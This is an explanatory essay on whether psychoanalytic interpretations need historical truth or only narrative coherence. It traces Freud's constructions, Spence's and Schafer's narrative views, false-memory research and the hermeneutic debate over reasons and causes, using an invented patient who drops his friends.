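# Narrative truth and historical truth in interpreting a person's motives

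## What an analyst's interpretation claims about a person

Psychoanalysis is both a theory of the mind and a talking treatment for psychological suffering. Sigmund Freud began to develop it in Vienna in the 1890s. The patient says whatever comes to mind, and now and then the analyst offers an interpretation, which is a statement about the motive behind something the patient says, does, dreams or suffers. For example, the analyst might say, "You resent your brother because he took your mother from you."

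An analyst's interpretation can be judged by two standards. It has narrative truth if it fits the patient's material into a continuous, complete and convincing story. It has historical truth if it corresponds to what happened, so any motive it names must have actually influenced the patient. The American psychoanalyst Donald Spence used both terms in the title of a 1982 book, and analysts and philosophers have argued ever since about whether narrative truth is enough.

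### Motives a person does not know about

Freud's case for unconscious motives relied on an experiment with hypnosis. In *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis*, Freud (1912) described how the French physician Hippolyte Bernheim hypnotised a person and ordered him to carry out some action at a fixed time after waking, say half an hour later. The person woke with no memory of the hypnosis. At the set time he felt an impulse to do the thing and did it, fully awake, without knowing why. Freud concluded that the order had been "active and unconscious at the same time". He thought neurotic symptoms work the same way. For example, a woman may keep vomiting because she has an unconscious idea that she is pregnant.

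In a late text quoted in LacanOnline's *Reading ‘The Unconscious’* (2010), Freud remarked that the onlookers in the experiment know the hypnotised man's real motive because they were there when he received the order. Nobody was there when the vomiting woman's idea took hold, so the analyst has to work back from the symptom to a cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sigmund Freud (1856—1939)* raises the obvious difficulty that the analyst can identify this cause only through the behaviour it should explain. Much of the later dispute is about what evidence, if any, could take the place of a witness.

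Freud explained people's ignorance of their own motives by repression, the pushing of an unbearable wish or memory out of consciousness. In *Über Psychoanalyse*, lectures he gave in Massachusetts, Freud (1909) told of a young woman who had grown fond of her brother-in-law. At her sister's deathbed, the thought "Now he is free and can marry me" came to her and revolted her. She fell ill with severe hysterical symptoms, and by the time she reached Freud she had forgotten the scene. She remembered it in treatment, with violent emotion, and by his account recovered. Freud compared repression to throwing a heckler out of a lecture hall and setting chairs against the door. The heckler then hammers on the door and disturbs the lecture more than before. The hammering corresponds to the symptom, a disguised substitute for the repressed wish.

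Freud at first used hypnosis to reach such memories. When he found that he could not hypnotise everyone, he insisted to patients that they did know, and that the right memory would come when he laid his hand on their forehead. This worked for a while, he says, but then patients began to produce ideas that were plainly not the missing memory. He kept those ideas because he assumed that nothing comes to mind by chance, so a wrong idea must be a disguised allusion to the right one. He therefore let patients talk along any line they liked, a method called free association. He also drew on transference, in which patients come to feel towards the analyst what they once felt towards parents or siblings. A patient who takes the analyst's summer holiday as a desertion may, on this theory, be repeating a very old feeling.

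Critics worried about suggestion, in which an interpreter's expectations produce the beliefs, memories or answers that seem to confirm them. A doctor who puts a hand on a patient's forehead and promises that the next idea will be the right one has weak grounds for treating that idea as evidence. In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) called the danger "enormously exaggerated" and asserted that no such abuse had ever occurred in his practice.

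### The child and the new baby

In the same paper, Freud separated two things that analysts say to patients. He used "interpretation" for remarks about a single element. For instance, one patient kept dreaming of the name "Jauner", and Freud proposed that it stood for "Gauner", a swindler. A construction is the analyst's account of a whole forgotten piece of the patient's early life. In Freud's example, the analyst tells the patient roughly this: Up to a certain age, you thought your mother belonged to you alone. Then another baby came, and you were gravely disappointed. Your mother left you for some time, and even after she came back she was never again devoted only to you. Your feelings towards her became mixed, and your father began to matter more.

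Freud gives the age as "your nth year" and mentions no symptom, so his construction is a template that would fit many eldest children. Suppose, for example, that a man comes to treatment because he drops every friend who grows close to someone else, and his analyst offers him this construction as the explanation.

The patient has now heard several kinds of claim. Some concern datable events, such as the birth of a sibling and the absence of a mother, which a birth certificate or a relative might settle. Others concern what a small child felt, which nobody recorded. The example leaves out a further, causal claim, but Freud's theory supplies it by holding that a patient's present symptoms are "the consequences of repressions of this kind". On this view, the man drops his friends because of a disappointment he no longer remembers. The analyst could be right that the baby arrived and the boy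 was furious, but wrong that this has anything to do with the man's friendships.

### The analyst as archaeologist

An analyst has to infer events that the patient has forgotten and the analyst never witnessed. Freud compared this work to archaeology. An archaeologist reconstructs the walls of a ruined house from its foundations, the number and position of its columns from hollows in the floor, and its wall paintings from fragments in the debris. The analyst likewise infers the forgotten years from scraps of memory, associations and the patient's behaviour.

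Freud acknowledged that archaeologists and analysts both have trouble dating what they find. An object found in a given layer may belong there, or a later disturbance may have moved it down. In the case of the man and his friends, his vivid sense of having lost his mother might come from the third year of his life, from a hospital stay when he was nine, or from a story she told him when he was fifteen. An analyst who traces it to the arrival of the baby is guessing when it began.

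Freud thought that the analyst had a large advantage over the archaeologist. Fire and plunder destroy buildings, so an archaeologist's reconstruction often reaches only "a certain degree of probability". In the mind, he held, "all of the essentials are preserved" normally, whereas archaeologists find this only in rare cases such as Pompeii or the tomb of Tutankhamen. The patient merely lacks access to them, and whether they come to light depends on the analyst's technique. But he cautioned that mental objects are far more complicated than buildings, and that analysts know too little about what they should expect to find.

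If the past survives intact, as Freud believed, a construction can be right or wrong about something definite, and a patient analyst can hope to reach it. If much of it has gone, or the child never stored it as memory, the analyst is no better placed than an archaeologist, and may be worse placed. Freud's grounds for believing in preservation were mostly clinical. In the 1909 lectures he took it as established that "the forgotten memories were not lost", because patients eventually produced them when he pressed. That is weak evidence, since a person can produce a memory that was never stored. Brewin (2020), in *Tilting at Windmills*, reports broad agreement that a memory of trauma that returns after a gap can be real, false or partly both. The paper argues against the critics of repression, yet it still treats unconscious repression as a disputed mechanism. Some theorists sympathetic to Freud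 no longer hope to retrieve lost memories at all. *Freud’s 1926 conjecture is confirmed* reports the view, associated with a recent revision of his theory called the Conscious Id model, that truly unconscious memories can never come back, and that therapists should work on how the patient repeats old patterns in the transference.

### Conviction in place of memory

In the archaeological picture, the work ends when the analyst offers a construction and the patient remembers, because the memory links the construction to the past. Freud conceded that "quite often" the patient never recollects what he repressed. He thought that if the analysis has gone properly, the patient instead acquires "an assured conviction of the truth of the construction", which has the same therapeutic result as a recovered memory. Freud found it puzzling that an incomplete substitute should have a complete effect, and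 left the question for a later enquiry.

Sophie de Mijolla-Mellor's *Construction/Reconstruction* traces Freud's 1937 idea to the "Wolf Man" case, which he published in 1918. There he already ranked a conviction of the reality of a scene the patient was supposed to have witnessed in infancy as "in no respect inferior to one based on recollection". Analysts still puzzle over the 1937 wording, and Hinz (2012) gave a whole journal article to it, *Constructions in Psychoanalysis*.

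The concession matters because memory had been the check on a construction. Suppose the man with the friends never remembers the baby's arrival, but becomes quite certain of it and stops dropping people. His improvement looks the same as if he had remembered. One observer can say that the construction worked because it was true. Another can say that it worked because he believed it, or because it gave him a usable story about himself, and that its truth contributed nothing. Freud took the first view without hesitation, and wrote a few pages later that a construction is effective only "because it recovers a fragment of lost experience". He gave no evidence for the "only", and the case he had just described is the one in which evidence is hardest to get. Abel (2011) concludes that Freud in his practice came to build the patient's story as a poet more than to discover it as an archaeologist.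 That may be fair to the practice, but it does not describe what Freud believed he was doing.

Freud also used the phrase "historical truth", but he meant something narrower by it than Spence's readers do. He suspected that people cannot be argued out of a delusion because it contains a fragment of real, forgotten childhood experience that has returned in distorted form. He called that fragment historical truth ("historic truth" in one English translation). Similarly, he thought that an anxious neurotic who expects a catastrophe has moved a terrifying event that really happened from the past into the future. De Mijolla-Mellor's *Historical Truth* contrasts this with what Freud called material truth, meaning literal truth. A belief can therefore contain historical truth in Freud's sense while nearly everything it states is false. In the later debate, and from here on, historical truth means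 correspondence to what happened, which such a belief mostly lacks.

Freud called delusions and analysts' constructions equivalents, both attempts at explanation and cure. If both can produce unshakeable certainty, then no one can use that certainty to tell them apart.

### Four questions about one story

When someone says that the construction about the new baby is "right", they could be answering any of these questions:

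- Does the story fit what the patient has said, dreamt and done?
- Does it help?
- Does the patient accept it?
- Did these events and motives cause the trouble?

Most combinations of yes and no answers to these questions are possible. The questions are easy to confuse because, when a treatment goes well, the answer to all of them seems to be yes.

More than one account can fit the same facts. The construction explains the man's jaylousy, his coolness towards his mother and his closeness to his father, but another account might explain them too: his family moved house when he was eleven, his best friend replaced him within a month, and he has left first ever since. Freud's career provides a real example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first took his patients' reports of childhood seduction as reports of events, then withdrew that theory and read them as fantasies,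 and some critics hold that the events were real after all. The reports made sense on either reading. A true account may also fit rather badly and make a poor story, as it would if the man's habit came mostly from temperament and one unlucky year at school.

Whether an interpretation helps a patient is also a separate question from whether it is true. According to the same encyclopedia, bleeding with leeches helped some patients even though the theory behind it was spurious. Freud held that patients gripped by guilt or a need to suffer get worse when the analyst offers them a correct construction, so in his view a true one can do harm, at least for a time. (He also inferred the truth of interpretations from cures, an argument that needs separate treatment.) Louis Sass argues that even if an interpretation can help without being true, it may not help unless the patient *believes* it is true,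 a point he thinks Spence neglected. The man with the friends might get nothing from an analyst who offered him a story, told him it might be invented, and asked whether he liked it.

Freud had elaborate rules for weighing a patient's yes or no to an interpretation and took neither at face value. Experiments give a more direct reason for caution about a patient's yes. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* describes the "lost-in-the-mall" study, in which researchers gave people a booklet with three true stories from their childhood and a false one about getting lost in a shopping mall. The researchers interviewed them three times and invited them between interviews to think about the events and imagine what might have happened. By the last interview, around 25% remembered the false event in part or in full. *False memories in forensic psychology* cites a reanalysis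 of 423 memory reports from earlier studies, which classed 22% as full false memories and a further 8.5% as partial ones. These studies show that ordinary people can come to remember an event because someone told them it happened. The participants were not patients, however, so we can't infer from these figures how often analysts implant childhood memories.

They also suggest another explanation for something Freud reported in 1937. After he offered a construction, some patients had recollections that they called "unnaturally distinct", but they recalled the faces of the people involved, the room or the furniture, never the event itself. Freud thought these were real memory traces that resistance had diverted to harmless details. But a patient who had just heard a construction and tried hard to picture the scene might have imagined those details.

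The causal question is the hardest to answer from inside the treatment. The session notes show how well the story fits, the patient's later life shows whether things improved, and the patient can say whether he believes it. Even a birth certificate and the aunt's testimony would only confirm that the events happened. Most children who gain a sibling do not grow up to drop their friends, so explaining why this man does requires finding out whether the early disappointment made any difference.

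## Narrative truth according to Spence and Schafer

In the early 1980s Donald Spence and another American psychoanalyst, Roy Schafer, proposed that a story's fit should count in its own right. Spence set out his view in *Narrative Truth and Historical Truth* (1982) and Schafer in *The Analytic Attitude* (1983). As Sass (1994) points out, both think that a patient who has to put his life into words, and into a coherent order, gives his experience an organisation that it mostly lacked before. Both also think that this organisation can heal him even though it is mostly new. But they disagree about whether there is a past independent of the story, and this affects what each can say about the man who drops his friends.

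### Spence's definition

Spence defined narrative truth as the criterion people use to decide that they have captured an experience to their satisfaction. It depends on continuity and closure, and on whether the pieces fit together with the finality of a work of art. People rely on it when they call something a good story, or when they feel that one solution to a murder mystery must be right. Spence added that a construction with narrative truth is as real as any other kind of truth, and that this new reality contributes to the cure.

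Taken literally, this definition describes the state in which people stop looking for an explanation. If the reader of a murder mystery feels certain that the butler did it, that certainty is a fact about the reader, and the butler may still be innocent. In *Actual Minds, Possible Worlds*, the psychologist Jerome Bruner drew a distinction that Spence later used himself: "arguments convince one of their truth, stories of their lifelikeness". By that standard, "narrative conviction" might have been a clearer name than "narrative truth" for what Spence had in mind.

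Spence gave lifelikeness so much weight because he thought that analysts almost never uncover historical truth, even when they believe they have.

### Putting the past into words

Freud told patients to act like a train passenger describing the view from the window to someone in the next seat. Spence (1983), in *Roy Schafer*, observes that this comparison assumes the scenery is simply there and that a good enough observer can report it. Spence doubted that the report could accurately convey the scenery. Much of what people remember from early childhood is images and feelings, and a patient has to choose words for them. Suppose the man with the friends pictures a hallway, a suitcase and his mother in her coat. He could say "she was leaving" or "she had just come home", and the picture may not show which is right. Once he has said "she was leaving", he'll find the sentence easier to remember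 than the picture, and the next time he may remember only the sentence.

The analyst then adds something too. Freud asked analysts to listen with "evenly hovering" attention, giving equal notice to everything, as a counterpart to the patient's free association. Spence argued that the two rules work against each other. If the patient says whatever comes to mind, his talk will be full of gaps, and a listener who wants to follow it has to fill them. Spence called this unwitting interpretation because the analyst doesn't notice doing it. When the patient mentions "my mother's kitchen," the analyst pictures a kitchen, probably one he has stood in. He pictures the mother in the same way, from some turn of phrase or from someone in his own life. He may feel that the picture is incomplete, Spence says, but he is less likely to feel that it is wrong, and he will probably never meet her, which would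 be the best way to correct it.

Analysts also use theory to fill gaps. In the 1983 essay, Spence mentions that analysts who treat an oldest child are constantly alert for traces of the second child's birth. The man with the friends was an oldest child, so his analyst may well have been looking for a baby before the patient mentioned one.

Spence next claims that an analyst who looks for a fit will nearly always find one. A patient talks for hundreds of hours, and the usual rules of interpretation allow an item to stand for something that resembles it, something that merely occurred next to it, or its opposite. As an invented example, suppose one session contains fifty items, such as a dream image, a slip of the tongue or a complaint about the trains. Suppose also that there are five permissible ways to link an item to the theme of losing one's mother, and that each has a one in twenty chance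 of working by luck. If the chances are independent, an item has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of linking to the theme in at least one way. The analyst should then expect around eleven links per session, even if the theme has nothing to do with this patient.

A careful, honest and observant analyst could still collect eleven links an hour, and they would feel like discoveries.

### How an interpretation becomes true

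If analysts can't recover the past and can nearly always find a story that fits, it is puzzling that interpretations ever help. Spence answered that an interpretation works through its effect on the patient and need not report anything. In passages quoted in Sass's essay (Partisan Review, 1994), Spence describes interpretations as involving an "aesthetic experience" and claiming "artistic truth". He advised analysts to begin with phrases such as "I wonder if", which invite the patient to try the story out.

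In Spence's account, an interpretation can "become true". The analyst tells the man that he lost his mother to a baby. He starts to describe his week in those terms, and the memories that come back to him fit the story. After a few months, the sessions are full of material that supports the interpretation, and some of it would not exist if the analyst had kept quiet.

Spence's phrase is exact for some interpretations. If the analyst says "you expect me to prefer my other patients", the man may begin to expect it, and the remark then becomes true because the analyst said it. This is possible because the remark is about the present. The construction about the baby is about the past, and nothing said forty years later can change whether the boy was disappointed. The man can come to *understand himself* as a displaced eldest child, which would be a new and possibly valuable fact about him. But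 it is a different fact from the one the analyst seemed to be asserting, and Spence's phrase makes it easy to confuse the two.

### Narrative smoothing

Other analysts learn about a treatment from the case report, and Spence thought that the evidence changes a good deal before it reaches that report. He called this change narrative smoothing. Loewus's (1993) dissertation *Psychoanalysis and Constructionalism*, which criticises Spence and defends Schafer, sets out the two forms of smoothing that Spence described in 1987.

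One form is editorial, in which the analyst writing up the case selects events that suit the theory and omits those that don't. The report on this patient would include the dream about a locked nursery and the sulk before the summer break. It would probably leave out the three sessions he spent on his boss, the friend he kept for eleven years although that friend married, and the afternoon he said the baby business left him cold.

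The other form of smoothing occurs during the session. The analyst presses some interpretations more than others, supports certain kinds of explanation, and hears one meaning in a tone of voice that could have several. A verbatim transcript would not remove this smoothing, because the patient has already adapted what they say to what the analyst responds to.

The two forms compound each other. The theory influences what the patient produces and then what the analyst reports, and the profession then cites the report in support of the theory. Spence thought by this stage "the theory becomes more interesting than the facts". In the 1983 essay he traced the habit to Freud, who never felt obliged to disclose all the facts of a case. Freud's followers learned to describe their clinical data in abstract terms instead of printing them. Nobody else had been in the room, so readers could not check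 whether the theory matched the observations. Sass, who is hard on Spence in other respects, credits him and his allies with showing that smoothing is real and that it shapes what therapists think they understand.

### What Spence wanted from case reports

Spence thought that a good story was more or less good enough in the consulting room, but he thought nearly the opposite about psychology as a body of knowledge. People often simplify his position by leaving out this distinction.

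In *When interpretation masquerades as explanation*, Spence (1986) distinguishes using an interpretation in treatment from publishing it as an explanation of the case. An analyst in treatment interprets to bring about insight and change in one person, and shouldn't be expected to present a reasoned argument from public data. Spence objects when the analyst then publishes the same interpretation as an explanation. He regards Freud's five famous case histories as landmarks of persuasion, and thinks they have made the profession less aware of the difference. He asks for a new kind of report in which readers could follow each link from evidence to conclusion without having to trust the author, and in which the conclusion might turn out to be false.

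In his 1982 book, Spence argues that a bare transcript would confuse an outsider, because so much of a session depends on what only the analyst and patient know. He therefore says the analyst should annotate it soon after the session with what he knew and thought at each point. The following year, Spence welcomed early projects that studied how analysts phrase their remarks and that coded transcripts for signs of transference. He expected computers holding large files of patients' speech to reveal regularities nobody had suspected.

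For the man with the friends, a record of this kind would include the sessions before the analyst first mentioned a baby, a note of when the analyst thought of the idea, and the unproductive sessions. A reader could then see whether the theme of losing someone to a newcomer appeared before the analyst introduced it. If it did, the theme is less likely to have come from suggestion during the treatment. Spence describes a coherent story as both a therapeutic tool and a hazard. He wanted such records because coherence convinces people whether or not the story is true.

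### Schafer's action language

Schafer objected to the vocabulary of metapsychology, Freud's most abstract theory, which describes the mind in terms of forces, energies and structures. An account in these terms might say that an impulse pushes towards consciousness and a repression is too weak to hold it, which leaves out the person. In *A New Language for Psychoanalysis* (1976), Schafer proposed to replace this vocabulary with what he called action language. The analyst should describe every psychological process, including thinking, wishing and dreaming, as something the person does. The description should use an active verb and, where needed, an adverb, rather than nouns or adjectives. In one example that Spence quotes, Schafer rewrites "He can't control his sexual drive" to say that the man "continues to act sexually even though he also wishes he did not".

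The proposal had a clinical purpose. Patients often describe their own conduct as something that happened to them, saying that an impulse seized them or that doubts crept into their minds. Schafer called this disclaimed action. The man in our example might say "a coldness comes over me and the friendship dies". In action language he would have to say "when Tom mentioned his new climbing partner, I coldly stopped answering his messages". The second sentence is less comfortable, but it has the advantage that someone could check his phone to see whether he stopped answering.

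Spence admired Schafer's ear for language but thought that his programme of action language failed. A patient who has agreed to say whatever comes to mind may stop speaking freely if the analyst holds him responsible for each phrase. Some of what matters most in analysis, such as the felt presence of a dead father, is hardly an action. And a theory built around a person who acts and chooses covers only conscious mental life. These seem to me fair objections to action language as a general theory, but they mostly don't undermine Schafer's clinical point about disclaimed action.

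Two of Schafer's rules matter for the dispute about truth. According to Loewus, Schafer held that any action can be described in innumerable ways, that no description is final, and that a new description does not cancel an old one. He also held that actions have reasons but not causes. That puts him close to the philosophers Paul Ricoeur and Jürgen Habermas, who read psychoanalysis as the interpretation of meanings.

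### Storylines and multiple histories

By 1980 Schafer had moved from the grammar of single sentences to the plots of whole analyses. In *Narration in the Psychoanalytic Dialogue*, he argues that the analyst's main problem is how to tell "the several histories of each analysis", and that a single chronological life history is the wrong goal. The analyst should start with moments in the session when the patient tells something, the analyst retells it, and the patient responds, and then work back from them to an account of infancy. Schafer therefore regards analysts' developmental theories more as narrative structures they have filled in than as sets of factual findings.

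Each school has its own storylines. Freud, as Schafer read him, had two main ones. In one, the child is a small beast that civilisation tames, doing it some harm. In the other, the mind is a machine that has to discharge energy. Melanie Klein, who analysed very young children, told of an infant recovering from murderous rage at the mother's breast. Heinz Kohut, the founder of self psychology, told of a child who lacks the responsive parent it needs to form a stable self.

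All of them could interpret the man with the friends. A Freudian might say that he wanted his mother to himself and hated the baby, and that he now treats every friend as the mother and every friend's friend as the baby. A Kleinian might say that he once attacked, in fantasy, the mother he could not own, and that he still spoils whatever he can't have entirely. A Kohutian might say that his parents were busy with a newborn and stopped responding to him, and that he has needed someone's undivided attention ever since to feel that he exists. Each could cite the same sessions as evidence.

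Schafer did not think that two of these analysts must be wrong. Loewus supports him with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Two historians of the Renaissance may use the same data, one stressing the battles and the other the art, and produce different histories without either making a mistake. The example works well for differences of emphasis but less well for the three analysts, who disagree about what the boy felt and what is driving the man. Two historians who gave different reasons for the same war would also disagree about more than emphasis.

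Loewus also constructs a case to illustrate retelling. A woman complains with contempt that her lover retreats from every quarrel. The analyst suggests that her contempt reflects a fear of her own anger, and then that she fears her anger because part of her wants to defeat her lover. By the end, she tells a story in which he retreats partly from an attack she makes without knowing it. The new story is richer than the old one and gives her something she could change. It also includes a claim about her lover's motives that no one has checked with him.

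Schafer stated his view of truth most directly in the 1983 book, where he wrote that the truth of a psychoanalytic fact resides ultimately "in the way it fits into the system of interpretation" that defines it. On a modest reading, the mother's three weeks in hospital are an event, but that she *deserted* the man is a fact within an analysis and depends on a system in which absences count as desertions. Few people would object to that. But Schafer also wrote, in a sentence that Sass quotes, "A version of the past can only be a narrative about past narratives." On this stronger reading, the three weeks in hospital are also part of somebody's telling, and there is nothing beneath the tellings for an analyst to reach.

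The aim of treatment changes accordingly. Feirstein (1997), summarising *The Analytic Attitude*, describes a patient who has learned to live by a confused and confining story, relives it in the transference, and laboriously revises it as a poet would. Schafer hoped that patients would become "more versatile, sophisticated, and relativistic historians of their lives". Sass (1994) grants that this could help people with too rigid an idea of themselves, but he worries about those who suffer from emptiness or cannot form stable relationships, some of whom may already have plenty of versatility.

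### Where Spence and Schafer disagree

Spence believed that there is a past which the analyst mostly cannot recover. For him, the boy either was or was not furious when the baby came home, but the analyst lacks access to that fact. In a passage that Loewus quotes from the 1987 book, Spence describes constructions as better and better approximations to a true final version that "will always elude us". Schafer doubted that anyone could have a fact free of narration, and he rejected the idea of a final version, even as an ideal. In his view, a life can have several right histories, and an analyst who finds two of them need not choose between them.

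If a cousin produced a home film of the boy, aged three, patting the new baby and asking to hold her, Spence would have to treat it as evidence, probably incomplete, about whether the construction is historically true. He could add that the construction may have helped the man whether or not it is true. Schafer could treat the film as one more text. An analyst might retell the patting as tenderness that covers rage, or might drop the story of the furious child because the film makes it clumsy. Either way, the analyst would be asking how the film fits into the history he and the patient are composing.

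Spence's position is easier to defend here. The film needs interpretation, a boy can pat a baby while hating her, and the cousin chose when to press the button. These facts justify caution about what happened in that room, but not the conclusion that nothing in particular happened there.

### Whether Spence remained a positivist

Philosophically minded critics have attacked Spence for that position. Sass and Woolfolk (1988), in *Psychoanalysis and the Hermeneutic Turn*, argue that his book is fundamentally empiricist and positivist in the classical sense, although readers took it to be hermeneutic. By this they mean, roughly, that it takes knowledge to rest on neutral data and treats interpretation as something people add. Spence assumes that the mind passively receives raw sensations and then projects meaning onto them, a picture that Heidegger, Gadamer and the later Wittgenstein all rejected.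 Sass and Woolfolk also find that he wavers between relativism about what analysts tell patients and objectivism about science.

The criticism of the two-stage picture weakens Spence's argument from language. A three-year-old in a hallway sees his mother going away, and the sight is already terrible to him or it isn't. He doesn't receive patches of colour and later add the thought that she is leaving. If experience has meaning from the start, a later account can be right or wrong about that meaning, and putting it into words need not be pure invention. Words can distort what the boy went through, but it doesn't follow that they gave it all of its meaning.

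The charge of wavering is less serious. An analyst can consistently apply one standard to remarks that are meant to help and another to published explanations, as Spence does in his 1986 paper. His best idea, that analysts smooth their cases, also requires some objectivism, because it assumes there were events to smooth over. Schafer's stronger view makes this hard to say, because the unsmoothed version would be just another telling. Spence can be faulted, though, for using the word "truth" for both standards, which encourages people to move from one to the other without noticing.

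In his *Partisan Review* essay, Sass adds the objection that claims like Spence's and Schafer's depend on a naive choice between absolute certainty and utter scepticism. Most historical knowledge lies in between. The man's aunt may remember a sullen autumn, a school report may record that he had stopped playing with the others, and a letter may show that his mother's absence came a year before the baby. None of these is decisive, but each should shift a reasonable person's estimate a little. Spence showed that sessions alone are a poor source for a patient's history, but this doesn't establish that the history is nearly impossible to know, especially as analysts rarely consult relatives.

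### Explanation without truth

The philosopher Paul Roth raised a different problem in 1991. If a psychoanalytic account explains by being a good narrative, and a good narrative doesn't have to be true, then an account can explain without being true, and it is unclear what such an account explains.

Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, mentions the police inviting a suspect to "tell his story" because they want him to explain the blood on his shirt. If he gives a moving, continuous and complete account of a nosebleed he never had, he has explained nothing, although he may have satisfied everyone in the room. Velleman thinks a story leads its audience through a sequence of feelings to a settled attitude, and that people who have worked out how to feel about some events are then liable to think they understand how the events came about. If he's right, a story could provide the full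 sense of closure that Spence included in his definition without explaining anything.

The analyst tells the man that he drops his friends because a baby once took his mother from him. The analyst could reasonably withdraw the "because" and offer the baby only as an image that might be worth thinking about, but then he would no longer be giving an explanation. If he keeps the "because", his claim could be false, however elegant the story is. Sass makes a similar point about the narrative form, which always refers to events beyond itself. People who tell the story of a life are normally understood to be saying that it went that way.

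Spence could reply that he doesn't assert the "because" as fact in the session and requires evidence for it in print. That policy is coherent for analysts but harder on the patient, who hears "because" and has no reason to think it means less than usual.

### Whether Schafer can reject a story

Schafer wrote that "The facts are what the analyst makes them out to be", and critics have argued that this leaves him no way to reject a story. If the system of interpretation determines the facts, it seems that a sufficiently inventive analyst could never be wrong.

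Schafer denied that all accounts are equally good. On Loewus's reading, he judges an account by whether it is consistent, coherent, complete and useful. He thought that a language for psychology is neither true nor false, but that it has, in a sense, more truth value than another if people can apply it more consistently and usefully. Loewus adds a check specific to analysis, in which the analyst compares what the patient says about other people with the patient's behaviour towards the analyst, which the analyst can at least observe.

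That check can give Schafer decent reasons to reject some stories, so the charge is too strong as it stands. Suppose the man insists that friends always tire of him, but in the sessions he is the one who cancels, usually in the week after the analyst has mentioned a colleague. "They tire of me" fits badly with this behaviour, and the analyst has grounds for dropping it in favour of "I leave first".

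Schafer's criteria don't rule out enough accounts, though. The story about the baby and the story about the house move at eleven both predict that the man will leave first, and both could be consistent, coherent and reasonably complete. Usefulness doesn't reliably separate them either. Loewus, criticising Spence's appeal to clinical benefit, argues that an analyst might do a patient good by deliberately lying to him, so clinical utility has no necessary connection with truth or rightness. He is correct, and his argument also applies to the usefulness on Schafer's list.

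The results of Schafer's tests also depend on who applies them. A Kleinian judges whether a story is complete by Kleinian standards, and will find Kohut's version of the man incomplete because it leaves out the rage. A Kohutian will say that the rage is a by-product. The tests can rule out a bad Kleinian story within Kleinian analysis, but they can't settle the disagreement between the two schools. Spence recognized this problem in 1983. He wrote that the less neutral the individual analyst turns out to be, the more urgently the field needs a neutral theory that could handle all the possible narratives, and he hoped that Schafer might supply one.

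None of Schafer's tests checks whether the baby's arrival affected how the man treats his friends. Since 1976, Schafer had been able to answer that he was offering the man's reasons for what he does and had never claimed to offer causes.

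## Whether motives can explain without being causes

Schafer's answer works only if an analyst can explain what someone does by naming a motive, without implying that the motive caused the behaviour. Lacour (2016), in *Adolf Grünbaum critique de Ricœur*, quotes a 1976 passage in which Schafer distinguishes reasons from causes. Reasons redescribe an action so that we can comprehend it, while a cause is a condition without which the action would not happen and with which it must happen.

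Very little counts as a cause by that definition. Smoking, for example, would not count as a cause of lung cancer, because some smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do. If Schafer meant only that motives don't compel actions in this way, hardly anyone would disagree. Freud thought that a symptom usually has several partial causes, which he called overdetermination. To argue that causal evidence doesn't bear on motives, Schafer would need to make the stronger claim that a motive could explain an action without making any difference to what the person did.

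Philosophers had been working towards a claim like this for decades. They defended what is now known as the hermeneutic reading of psychoanalysis, the view that psychoanalysis interprets meanings, as a reader interprets a text, and does not discover causes as a natural science does. (The word "hermeneutics" began in the seventeenth century as a name for interpreting the Bible.) In its simplest form the argument goes like this:

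1. Psychoanalysis deals with the meaning of what people say, do, dream and suffer.
2. We grasp a meaning by understanding it.
3. Understanding a meaning is different from explaining an event by its cause.
4. So the tests that scientists use for causal claims do not apply to psychoanalytic interpretations.

On this view, an analyst who tells the man that he lost his mother to a baby is doing roughly what a critic does in explaining why Hamlet hesitates, and critics aren't expected to test such explanations with a control group.

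### Four versions of the argument

Karl Jaspers, a German psychiatrist and philosopher, accepted causal explanation elsewhere in psychiatry but objected that Freud practised a "psychology of meaning" and mistook it for causal explanation. Grünbaum (2012) quotes this objection in *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis*.

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin reached a similar conclusion in the late 1940s from ordinary speech. We ask one sort of question to learn someone's reason for doing something and another to learn the cause of a bodily movement, and Toulmin thought that psychoanalysis answers the first sort. Other philosophers, influenced by Wittgenstein, added an argument from logic. A cause and its effect have to be separate things, like a match and a fire. But we can't describe wanting to snub Tom without mentioning snubbing him, so the want and the action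 seem too closely tied for one to cause the other.

Paul Ricoeur, a French philosopher, adopted Toulmin's conclusion in his 1965 book on Freud, published in English as *Freud and Philosophy*. "A motive and a cause are completely different", he wrote, in a passage that Trotter (2016) cites in *The Debate Between Grünbaum and Ricœur*. Ricoeur conceded that psychoanalysis fails badly if we judge it as an observational science, and he therefore classed it with history. Even in 1965, though, he was less definite than the quoted sentence suggests. Lacour points to another passage in the book where Ricoeur says that psychoanalytic explanation resembles causal explanation, because it concerns things outside the person's awareness, but never becomes identical to it.

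Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist, accepted in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968) that analysts find causes. Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, explains that Habermas sorted knowledge into three kinds. The natural sciences aim at prediction and control, the humanities at mutual understanding, and "critical" theories free people from constraints that they have unknowingly placed on themselves. Psychoanalysis was his model of a critical theory. Habermas thought that a repressed motive causes the patient's symptom, but by a "causality of fate" that differs from the causality of nature, because the patient can dissolve the link by reflecting on it. Analysis therefore works by "overcoming causal connections themselves" rather than by making use of them as an engineer does.

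An objection that refutes Toulmin's position may not refute Habermas's, because Toulmin has to show that motives aren't causes at all, while Habermas has to show that some causes are of a kind natural science can't handle.

### Grünbaum's targets

Adolf Grünbaum was a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh who turned to psychoanalysis in the 1970s. In the opening part of *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), he attacks the hermeneutic reading, with separate chapters on Habermas, Ricoeur and George Klein, an American psychologist who had praised Freud's clinical theory for trying to state reasons rather than causes.

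Those chapters address the other three, although people sometimes treat this book as an answer to Spence and Schafer. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Grünbaum criticised Schafer's hermeneutic reading in a later book, *Validation in the Clinical Theory of Psychoanalysis* (1993). His argument about reasons and causes also applies to Schafer, because Schafer relied on the same distinction as Klein. It applies much less to Spence, who already wanted evidence for published explanations.

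Jaspers, Habermas and Ricoeur all said that Freud misunderstood his own work when he called it natural science. Habermas traced the mistake to Freud's model of mental energy, which nobody had tested by measurement. Grünbaum answered that Freud gave up his early neurological model after 1896 and from then on based his claim to be scientific on what he observed in patients. In *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1986), Grünbaum accused the leading hermeneutic writers of imposing "an alien philosophy" on psychoanalysis.

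Grünbaum's reading of Freud seems more accurate. But an analyst today can drop Freud's ambitions without misreading him, so what Freud believed doesn't settle what that analyst is entitled to say.

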